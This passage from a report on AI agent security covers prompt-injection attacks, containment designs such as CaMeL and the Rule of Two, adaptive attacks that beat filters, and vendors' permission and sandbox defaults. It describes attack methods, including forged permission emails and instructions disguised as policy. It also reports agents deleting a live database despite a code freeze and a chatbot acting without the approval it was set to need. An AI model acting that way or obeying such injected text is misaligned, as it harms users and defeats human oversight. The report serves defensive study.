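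The other possibility is that accidents really do cause harm more often than attacks. Wang and colleagues found some experimental evidence for this when they ran 108 replications of 96 incidents on five current models. All five models caused harm more often in incidents without an attacker than in those where an outsider's text contained instructions. The gap was large for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which caused harm in 26% of sessions without an attacker and in none of the 138 sessions with an outsider's instructions. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates were nearly equal, at 29% and 28%.

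This result does not extend to every kind of attack. When the attacker supplied a malicious tool or skill that the user had chosen to install, the models caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions. Across all attacks, three of the five models did worse with an attacker than without one. The experiment measured only what happens after an agent encounters a hazard, so it doesn't show how often agents encounter one. Many projects already contain ordinary hazards, such as a shared database, while an attack requires someone to prepare it.

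Accidents are probably the more common of the harms people notice, so the users' complaints are a reasonable account of their own experience. Theft that goes unnoticed is much harder to judge, and the specialists' warnings may be the better guide to it.

Whether an agent is confused or hijacked affects which safeguards help. A filter that looks for malicious instructions would not have helped Lemkin, because nobody had injected any. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a warning that stated the hazard and its consequence, for example that running the tests would erase the live database, reduced harm for all five models. Repeating the user's rule still left harm in 67% to 80% of sessions. Denying the agent credentials for the live database would have protected Lemkin's records in either case.

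## Why did hope in filters give way to limiting what an agent can do?

Early defences against prompt injection were meant to stop a model from following instructions in untrusted text, through better-worded prompts, delimiters or a second model that looked for attacks. The alternative is to assume the model will sometimes follow such instructions and to limit the harm it can do. Honeycomb's developers had reasoned this way in 2023, but their query tool needed to do very little. Researchers later tried to apply this idea to assistants that read private email and act on it.

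### Why stopping 99% of attacks may not be enough

An attacker who can keep trying has a good chance of getting past even a filter that stops 99% of attacks. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63% for 100 attempts. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that companies often advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks. An attacker would have a better than even chance of getting past such a filter within 14 independent attempts.

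The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it can't predict how often a particular product will fail. A filter that blocks an email today will probably block the same email tomorrow, so sending it 100 times may achieve nothing. The 1% that gets through may be a few wordings that nearly always work, and an attacker who finds one can use it on every customer of the same product. However, a company may notice repeated attempts and block the sender, and someone who emails a stranger's assistant may never find out why an attack failed.

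### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant in two. A "privileged" LLM takes the user's requests and can use tools. A "quarantined" LLM reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the assistant works like this:

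1. The privileged model asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name `$VAR1`. The privileged model sees only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`, and the controller gives the email to the quarantined model.
4. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the user reads the summary.

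If the email contains an order to delete the inbox, the only model that reads the order cannot delete anything. Willison still called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection. A malicious summary could also persuade the user to paste private data into an attacker's website.

In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another flaw. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. A malicious line in the notes can make that model return the attacker's address, so the assistant sends the document to the attacker.

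Their own design, CaMeL, tracks where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and records the origin of every value. Because the address came from the notes, the interpreter treats it as untrusted. If the user's policy allows email only to trusted recipients, the interpreter stops and requires approval, so no model has to judge whether the address looks suspicious.

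Willison thought CaMeL was the first credible defence against prompt injection that didn't depend on adding more AI. But its designers wrote that it did not fully solve the problem, because users have to write and maintain the policies and may tire of approving exceptions.

### Six patterns and two rules of thumb

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), appeared in June, a few weeks after Beurer-Kellner and a colleague had published the attack on GitHub's MCP server. The researchers doubted that anyone could make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current models, so they asked which useful agents developers could build safely. Their principle was that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They described six ways to achieve this, at least in part:

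- **Action selector:** The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
- **Plan-then-execute:** The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, a malicious calendar entry can change the message but not the recipient.
- **Map-reduce:** A separate model reads each document and can return only a restricted answer, such as whether the document is an invoice. A malicious file can at worst pass itself off as an invoice.
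- **Dual LLM:** This is Willison's design from 2023.
- **Code-then-execute:** The model writes a program before it reads the untrusted data, as in CaMeL.
- **Context minimisation:** The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer, so a customer can't talk a sales chatbot into a discount.

These patterns help people who build agents, but not people who connect ready-made tools to an agent. Willison wrote the lethal trifecta post for these users. He advises them never to combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, and warns that MCP encourages people to mix tools that together provide all three.

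Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, turned this into a rule for developers. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

1. It processes untrustworthy input.
2. It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
3. It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties should have human supervision. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes such as deleting files, which can do damage without leaking data.

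Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes. Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database without any malicious input, so it needed only the second and third properties. A coding agent that can change production systems but reads only trusted data, one of Meta's examples of an acceptable design, could make the same mistake.

### What an email agent would lose

Consider an agent that reads a person's inbox, summarises messages and sends replies. Each restriction removes something that its owner might want:

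| Restriction | What the agent can still do | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Open a folder on request | Write a reply based on a message |
| Plan-then-execute | Send a schedule to a named colleague | Change its plan after reading an email |
| Dual LLM | Show the user a summary | Choose its next step from what a message says |
| CaMeL | Send a document to a known contact | Write to an address it found in an email without asking |
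| Rule of Two, trusted senders only | Read the inbox and reply freely | Deal with messages from strangers |
| Rule of Two, no private data | Practise on a test account | Work with the real inbox |
| Rule of Two, restricted sending | Read and summarise everything | Write to new people without approval |

A request such as "deal with whatever came in this morning" conflicts with almost every row, because the agent has to read the messages to know what to do. Restricted sending probably reduces the agent's usefulness the least, and Willison also considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three capabilities to remove.

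It is hard to close every route by which an agent can send data out. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, could connect only to approved internet addresses by default. In January 2026, PromptArmor found that an attacker could still use it to steal files, because the approved addresses included Anthropic's own service, where the attacker could have an account. In July, Willison described how Ayush Paul had made Claude reveal a user's name one letter at a time by following a series of links. Anthropic stopped this by preventing Claude's web tool from following links it found on pages it had fetched. A gap of this kind can have a definite fix, unlike a weakness in a filter.

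Restrictions also fail when developers put them in the wrong place. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar assistants. All four enforced limits on file access at the same privilege level as the software that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over that software could get past the limits. Several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. The researchers thought established operating-system techniques could fix many of the weaknesses, but that running these assistants safely took detailed knowledge and careful configuration.

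### Tests with attackers who adapt

Most of these designs came before the strongest evidence against filters. Researchers had usually tested defences against a fixed list of known attacks, which is a poor guide to security because attackers can change their attacks to get past a defence. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues adapted their attacks to eight defences and got past each one more than half the time.

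*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) did this on a larger scale. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Some defences added instructions to the prompt, some trained the model to resist attacks, some filtered text, and some ran a hidden test that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about. For each defence, the team chose an automated method that wrote an attack, scored the result and revised the attack. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

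The team defeated most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the defences' developers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Spotlighting, which marks passages so that the model can tell trusted text from untrusted, let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks but over 95% of adapted ones. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. The human participants collectively succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69%.

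Many successful attacks didn't look like attacks. One that got past a filter was disguised as a company policy that rescheduling a meeting also required deleting a certain file. A filter strict enough to block that sentence would also block many real policies.

When Nasr and colleagues tested filters, they let the automated attacker see the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger sending an email could not do. They also allowed a great deal of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much computing that would take. Their results show that these filters can't guarantee safety, but they don't show how often an ordinary criminal would succeed.

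Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested a weaker attacker, who didn't know which defence was in use and could see only when an attack worked. Starting from known attacks, an LLM considered why each had succeeded or failed and wrote a new version, for six rounds. The team tested ten defences on five models. These are some of their results for GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model:

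| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attack | Success of adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filters text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI | Filters text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts tool calls, with an LLM as judge | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Nasr and colleagues' stronger attackers beat the same filters far more often, succeeding 71% of the time against PIGuard and over 90% against Protect AI. The two teams used different models and tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the attackers' resources probably explain much of the gap.

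The success of attacks also depended on the user's request. With PIGuard in place, adapted attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified the whole task, such as changing an address to one given in the request. They succeeded 54.2% of the time when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as everything on an online to-do list. A malicious entry on a to-do list looks much like the others, so a filter has little to detect. Three defences that limited the agent's actions kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of request. Some of the same researchers had designed one of these defences, ROPE, so they had an interest in that result.

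Both approaches made agents less useful. CaMeL protected agents best overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed. PIGuard and Protect AI reduced the number of completed tasks by between a quarter and a half, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed. Progent, which restricts tool calls, and ROPE lowered the completion rate by at most seven percentage points. Wang and colleagues separately tested eight defences for *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Some that controlled the agent's actions used up to three times the computing resources.

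### Could anyone fix it completely?

Sahar Abdelnabi was one of the researchers who named indirect prompt injection in 2023. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (May 2026), Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argued that separating instructions from data would not be enough, even if someone managed it. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and say that the head of department has approved it. The approval is a factual claim, not a hidden command. An agent that believes every such claim will pay fraudsters, but it will refuse genuine refunds if it ignores them all.

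The proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the approval for a payment is real, and in the other, an attacker made it up. Without further evidence, the agent must pay with the same probability, *p*, in both. It therefore falls for the attack with probability *p* and refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. An agent that is fooled only one time in ten would refuse nine out of ten genuine requests.

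The proof assumes that the agent cannot check the claim. If it can look up the approval in the company's records, verify a digital signature or ask the user, the two situations no longer look the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they have not shown that an indistinguishable pair always exists. They expect such cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision. That forecast is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof.

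They also tested an email assistant, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had authorised it only to read messages. An attacking model had access to the assistant's instructions and revised its emails up to 15 times in each of three runs. It made the assistant send an email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with under 1% for emails it had not revised. Its most common method was to forge an earlier message in which the user gave permission. Without further changes, the best emails also worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4.

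This is strong evidence against relying on a model's judgement but weaker evidence against containment. The user hadn't asked the assistant to send any email, so a plan-then-execute assistant would have had no sending step for the attacker to exploit. Containment would help less with the travel refund, where the agent has to act on what an email says.

### The case for better models

Newer models resist prompt injection much better than the ones developers used in 2023. In AutoDojo, the fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Fable 5, adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against that model, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, Fable 5's sister model, had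 the best result so far on an outside company's prompt injection benchmark.

Early in 2026, VentureBeat compared three developers and found that only Anthropic had published how attack success rates changed between one attempt and 200. OpenAI's safety report had no equivalent. When a company gives only a single-attempt rate, customers have to guess what a persistent attacker could do.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automatic check replaces most permission prompts. Anthropic had commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee, wrote that the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

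Soon afterwards, Johann Rehberger, who had demonstrated the ChatGPT plugin leak in 2023, tried an attack designed for Claude Code. Heaton (2026) reported in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that it worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. Heaton thought such scores support a narrower claim than readers assume, but didn't consider Anthropic's figure dishonest.

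Simple statistics support Heaton's point. If no attack succeeds in *n* independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 720 trials, that is 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are not really independent, and if each scenario counts only once, the limit rises to about 4%. Neither figure applies to kinds of attack that weren't tested.

The problem persists in later models too. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from November 2026, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider it tested. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it benefits from showing that models are vulnerable.

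Imperfect filters can still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues recommend them as one part of a defence because they stop unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install. In AutoDojo, PIGuard cut the success rate of adapted attacks on GPT-4o-mini from 52.4% to 28.0%, which would mean far fewer victims if attackers didn't try again.

Partial protection is more valuable against accidents than against attackers. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. When an agent is about to delete files by mistake, nobody is searching for the 11% that auto mode misses, so it should prevent most such accidents.

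This distinction helps explain why Willison disagreed with The Economist. In September 2025, the magazine suggested that AI developers should work like Victorian engineers, who built bridges stronger than necessary because they couldn't trust their iron. Willison liked the comparison in general but rejected it for security. Safety margins are a sensible protection against mistakes like the one that deleted Lemkin's database, but they work less well against an attacker who can keep looking for a weakness.

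### Who changed their minds?

Some developers were talking about containment by late 2025. A practitioner's post about Meta's rule, also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), begins "Hard boundaries becoming popular!" The practitioner recalled that only months earlier AI companies and app developers had been saying prompt injection could be fixed, and added that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still said so.

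Others used the trifecta to decide what to build. The blog post *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* explained it in plainer language because its writer thought few people realised how much it restricted agents. Phoenix's *The Lethal Trifecta* told developers that any two of the three capabilities were "survivable". That is true of the data theft Willison had in mind, but an agent with only two can still delete files or mislead its user.

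Many teams apparently continued to rely on filters. A developer writing on DZone, a site for programmers, had repeatedly seen teams filter inputs, escape dangerous characters and consider the job done. "That mental model is wrong", the developer wrote, citing Nasr and colleagues' results. These posts show that the new view had spread beyond researchers, but people who blog about agent security probably worry about it more than most developers do. In the 2025 Hacker News discussions of GitHub's MCP server and Microsoft 365 Copilot, some developers recommended narrower permissions, while others still proposed labelling untrusted text or forcing the model's output into a strict format.

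Some of the people most optimistic about better models build them. At a conference in summer 2026, Cat Wu of Anthropic said that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack" and that almost everyone there used auto mode. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) put more weight on boundaries, advising security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts and to keep its tasks within permitted limits.

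Willison wanted to believe Anthropic's results but asked for more independent confirmation. One remaining worry was a malicious software package whose installation instructions look normal, because a coding agent has good reason to follow them. He planned to put more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

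## How did vendors' warnings and defaults change?

Companies that sell LLM products have warned about prompt injection since at least 2023. A warning protects only people who read it and act on it, so a product's default settings matter at least as much. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough dated documents to compare the two:

| Date and product | Risk the company named | Who was to prevent it | Default |
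|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, ChatGPT plugins | Prompt injection, spam, misuse of data | Mainly OpenAI | OpenAI's browser only fetched pages, and its code tool had no internet access |
| June 2023, function calling | Instructions in a tool's output | Developers | The developer's program decided whether to run each call |
| October 2024, computer use | Instructions in web pages or images | Developers | Developers supplied the computer |
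| February 2025, Claude Code | Unintended actions | The user | Asked before changing files, running commands or using the network |
| October 2025, Claude Code's sandbox | Approval fatigue, prompt injection | The user, by turning it on | Off |
| April 2026, Codex's auto-review | Approval fatigue, users removing limits | A second AI agent, if the user chose it | Sandbox on, with the user as reviewer |
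| August 2026, Claude Code | Destructive or irreversible actions | An automated check | Check on for individual and team plans |

### From fetching pages to moving a mouse

OpenAI knew about prompt injection when it launched plugins. *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) reported that OpenAI's testers had used plugins without safeguards to carry out prompt injection and send fraudulent emails. The company responded mostly by imposing restrictions itself. For example, the browsing plugin could retrieve pages but not submit forms, which OpenAI said reduced some risks without eliminating them.

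OpenAI was less cautious about a plugin that searched a person's or company's documents, including emails. It wrote that the plugin had no external effects and that the main risk was data authorisation and privacy. This was true of the plugin alone, but Rehberger showed two months later that it did not hold when plugins were combined.

With function calling, the developer's program ran the calls, so the developer had to add any confirmation step. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) called the safety of tools an open research question, though developers could already use the feature. OpenAI later let developers who connected ChatGPT to outside services decide which actions to mark as "consequential". According to OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions*, ChatGPT asks for confirmation before every marked action and removes the "always allow" button.

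In 2023, OpenAI advised developers to rely on trusted tools. In its current *Security & Privacy* guidance, OpenAI tells plugin developers to assume that prompt injection will reach their servers and to request only the access they need.

Anthropic's computer use feature, released in October 2024, let Claude look at screenshots, move a mouse and type. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* named prompt injection as a concern and told beta users to "take the relevant precautions". The documentation warned more bluntly, in a large red box, that Claude would sometimes follow commands in web pages or images even when they conflicted with the user's instructions, as Willison (2024) reported in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*. Anthropic suggested keeping Claude away from sensitive data. Its more detailed advice, which Willison (2024) quoted a day later, included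 using a dedicated virtual machine and keeping a human involved.

Only the developer could isolate the computer that Claude operated, because Anthropic did not supply it. Anthropic did provide a demonstration that ran in a container. It argued that releasing the feature while models were fairly weak would let it work on the safety problems before the stakes were too high.

Two years later, Anthropic's *Computer use tool* carried almost the same warning. By then Anthropic had trained the model to resist prompt injection and added classifiers that scan screenshots for it, but told developers that the earlier precautions still mattered. Developers no longer had to mark their requests as beta.

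### Asking, and ways to stop asking

Claude Code started with the simplest control, which was to ask the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. It could read files freely. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, explained that this seemed workable because most users were developers, who could read a command and judge its risk. Approval fatigue appeared within weeks, and users approved about 93% of the requests.

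An allowlist lets certain actions run without an approval request. Some entries are built into the product. Claude Code, for instance, never required approval for `echo`, which just prints text. Users can add their own entries, usually by choosing "always allow" when a request appears. Microsoft 365 Copilot normally offers that choice when a plugin retrieves information, but not when it changes or deletes something. OpenAI lets some ChatGPT users allow all read actions, or all actions that ChatGPT classifies as low-risk.

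OpenAI recommends adding precise commands to an allowlist, such as one that runs a project's tests, rather than allowing every command that begins with `python`. A Python program can do almost anything on a computer, so the broader rule amounts to approving almost everything in advance, however narrow the other entries are.

Anthropic and OpenAI also offer less restricted settings, with warnings in their names. Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` skips approval altogether, and Anthropic describes it as unsafe in most situations. OpenAI says Codex's `danger-full-access` removes the limits on files and network access.

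Codex also had a less alarming shortcut, `--full-auto`, which kept the agent in a sandbox but never asked for approval. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, writes that OpenAI never listed it in the program's help text, but that people used it widely in scripts because it was the easiest way to run the agent unattended. OpenAI discouraged its use and then removed it in 2026.

By 2026, OpenAI considered the approval requests themselves a security problem. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe frustrated users, including some at OpenAI, who switched to full access, wrote very broad rules or approved commands they didn't understand.

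### Limits that don't depend on a person's attention

Anthropic added an optional sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) gives two reasons: constantly clicking on permission prompts slowed developers down and made them less careful. The sandbox limits in advance which folders the agent's commands can change and which internet addresses they can contact. Anthropic wanted both limits because an agent that could reach the whole internet could send files out, while one that could change any file might be able to remove the network limit.

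The agent can work freely inside those boundaries and requests permission only to cross them. Anthropic later reported that this cut permission prompts by 84%.

At launch, Anthropic promised that the sandbox would keep even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated". It was more cautious in 2026. In March it called sandboxes high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability and any task that needs access to the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. In May it wrote that many of its most surprising security failures had involved containment. Established operating-system components had held up well, but the newer software Anthropic had written around them was weaker.

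Claude Cowork had a stricter boundary from the start. Anthropic didn't think office workers should have to judge whether shell commands were safe, so it ran the first version inside a full virtual machine that was always on. The workers could still choose which folder to share. Developers, whom Anthropic considered better able to protect themselves, had to turn on their own sandbox.

Codex's sandbox is on by default. On a developer's own computer, the default settings block network access and limit writing to the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The cloud version removes passwords and other secrets before the agent starts work.

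OpenAI restricts Codex more tightly for its own staff than for ordinary customers. OpenAI (2026) described administrator settings that require Codex to stay in its sandbox and that employees cannot override. The company also lists the internet addresses Codex may contact, requires approval for unfamiliar ones, and logs what the agent does. Other organisations can impose similar rules, but individual developers have to choose them.

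### A second model as the reviewer

Anthropic released Claude Code's auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called the existing defaults "purposefully conservative" but noted that they prevented users from starting a large task and walking away.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the system handles an action:

1. Reading, searching and editing files inside the project go ahead without review.
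2. For most other actions, a classifier makes a quick decision and errs towards blocking.
3. If it flags the action, a slower check reasons about whether the user authorised it.
4. If the answer is no, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task.
5. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes, but not Claude's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that Claude couldn't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. A separate check scans web pages, files and tool results for malicious instructions and warns Claude about any it finds.

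Anthropic designed auto mode mainly with accidents in mind, because its internal records contained several. In one, Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a shared repository. In another, it tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic called this behaviour "overeager" because Claude was trying to help but went beyond what the user wanted.

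The classifier missed 17% of the 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's test, all of which came from real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to clean up some work, for example, doesn't give permission to overwrite its history.

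In March, Anthropic recommended auto mode to people who would otherwise have skipped permission checks. It said the change was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviewed every action carefully. It also warned against using auto mode to replace careful human review of important infrastructure.

Less than five months later, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, except for users who had already chosen another setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) changed the standard of comparison to "an average user clicking through prompts" and concluded that auto mode was at least as safe. The company's experiment with paid testers and its own records both supported that conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user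 hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Auto mode had also improved. After Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested it with artificial attacks and suggested changes, the share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had commercial reasons for the switch too. Among its business customers, auto mode users produced about 25% more pull requests, and the company wanted people to leave its newer models running for hours.

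OpenAI's auto-review has a narrower job, because the sandbox handles most actions first. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven it rejected, so only three reached a person, compared with all 720 under manual approval.

OpenAI said explicitly that auto-review offers no guarantees. The company's testers had misled the reviewer into approving commands, and the reviewer does not check what happens inside the sandbox. Auto-review was opt-in at release, and the documentation still lists the user as the default reviewer.

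Automated review spread quickly. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries, 15 asked for approval during a task, and 14 accepted written rules. Wang, Li and Tian found none that used an LLM to check actions against the user's original request, and took this as evidence that companies had learned to rely on people. That finding was already questionable because Anthropic's preview did something very similar, and Anthropic had made it the default by August.

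Their criticism of written rules holds up better. Many products let developers write instructions in a project file, but the agent itself has to interpret and obey them. The researchers compare this to asking the agent "to promise to behave". Lemkin's code freeze had the same weakness, since it also relied on the agent to obey.

### Warnings that the product contradicted

Anthropic advises developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data when it operates a computer. On the same page, it explains how to put a username and password in the prompt if Claude needs to log in, and warns that doing so increases the risk from prompt injection. Many useful tasks require an account, so developers often have to either go against the advice or not use Claude for those tasks.

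Some settings didn't do what their labels suggested. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it sometimes approved an action itself. In one case it created a draft email without asking, and when they questioned it, Claude replied that their request had implied permission. They could prevent this only by removing its access to the tool. In Claude Cowork, they found no way within the app to permanently withdraw a folder permission.

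ChatGPT was inconsistent between modes. In an ordinary chat, it asked for approval of every action that had a permission setting. In agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer, Michael and Roesner found no permission settings, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without the approval it needed in a chat. The more autonomous mode therefore gave users less control over individual actions. Although the researchers couldn't see the companies' code and the products may have changed since, the researchers reasonably concluded that frequent requests for approval can create an "appearance of control".

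In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that defences based on a model's judgement would never be completely effective and couldn't stand alone, but in August it made one such defence, a classifier, the default in Claude Code. Developers who accept this default without also turning on the sandbox depend much more on the classifier than those who use both. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

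### Shared responsibility

In June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, which divides responsibility among several groups. Companies that build models should keep working on defences against prompt injection, and those that deploy agents should isolate them and limit their access. Toolmakers and the websites that agents visit also have roles. Users decide what to use an agent for and how much access to give it, and the possible damage grows with that access.

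The Forum considered permission prompts insufficient. It warned that prompts people ignore or click through might create an "illusion of oversight", and recommended limits that an agent cannot override. It also wrote that security advice should match what each group directly controls. By that standard, Anthropic's computer use warning was reasonable, because developers controlled the machine. It is harder to hold a user responsible for ChatGPT's agent mode if the user has no permission settings to adjust.

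On one reading, the companies learned from deployment. They asked users about every action, saw that people stopped paying attention, and built sandboxes and then automated reviewers. Both companies published their reviewers' weaknesses, and Anthropic's move to auto mode relieved users of a tedious job. Anthropic also stopped charging individual and team customers for the classifier's extra computing.

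Approval fatigue was already known before agents were deployed. Wang, Li and Tian point to browser warnings, which people had been clicking through for years, and Michael and Roesner cite earlier research showing that people grant too many permissions when requests overwhelm them. Anthropic and OpenAI could have expected the same with agents. The companies' reasons for changing course are also self-reported, mostly from times when they had a new feature to promote.

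The less charitable reading is that the companies released riskier features and left users to deal with the danger. The main warning for computer use supports this reading, since it has barely changed since 2024 even though the feature is no longer in beta. Anthropic also acknowledged in May 2026 that it now routinely gave Claude a level of access inside the company that it would have rejected a year earlier. It argued that failures had become less likely but could do more damage, and that the benefits justified the risk.

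For coding agents, the first reading fits the evidence better. Anthropic took over most of the decisions that permission prompts had left to users. If it had mainly wanted to shift responsibility to users, it could have kept the prompts, which gave it a record of the user agreeing to each action. But it did not promise to get every decision right, and it still asks users to judge which tasks are safe to leave to the agent.

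## How did advisories and official guidance classify the risk?

Suppose a researcher finds that hidden text on a web page can make an agent leak a private file, and reports this to the company that sells the agent. If the company accepts the report as a vulnerability, the researcher may be paid a bounty, the flaw may get a CVE number, and customers should get a patch. If the company considers the flaw a general limitation of LLMs, it may thank the researcher and change nothing. If it blames the user for giving the agent too much access, it will probably do no more than add a warning to the documentation.

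The label also affects developers who never hear about the report. Many companies use software that checks their installed packages against published advisories, so a flaw without an advisory doesn't set off an alert.

### Which reports companies accept

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. These policies set out how outsiders can report flaws and which flaws the company wants reported. They found that 96 companies (36%) had no public reporting channel, not even an email address. Another 40% paid bounties, 16% had a formal policy but didn't pay, and the remaining 8% just listed a contact. Only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems.

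The researchers divided the companies into three types:

- **Proactive (46 companies):** These companies explain how to report AI problems. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic actively encourage reports, while Amazon and Apple simply add AI to their existing rules. OpenAI and GitHub send AI problems to a separate channel that pays nothing.
- **Silent (115 companies):** These companies accept security reports, but their own policies don't mention AI. The code editor Cursor is one of them, although it has patched a flaw that let prompt injection run code.
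- **Restrictive (103 companies):** Seven of these companies refuse reports about AI. The other 96 have no reporting channel at all.

"Restrictive" is a harsh name for the last group, since a company that accepts no reports hasn't singled out AI.

Among the policies that did mention AI, acceptance depended heavily on how they described the problem:

| Problem named in the policy | Times accepted | Times excluded |
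|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Bypassing authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

One attack can fit two categories. An email that makes an assistant send a customer's files to a stranger is both prompt injection and unauthorised access to data. A researcher who reports the unauthorised access and mentions the injection as the method probably has a better chance of a bounty.

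Google rejected reports of jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because a complete fix may be infeasible. The first reason distinguishes jailbreaks from attacks by a third party, but the second applies equally to prompt injection. OpenAI likewise argued that problems in a model don't suit bounty programmes because they are not separate flaws that it can fix directly. Seven companies excluded some reports because they considered the reported behaviour normal for the product.

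Companies that paid for AI flaws rarely treated them as minor. Of the 33 bounty programmes with public prices for these flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

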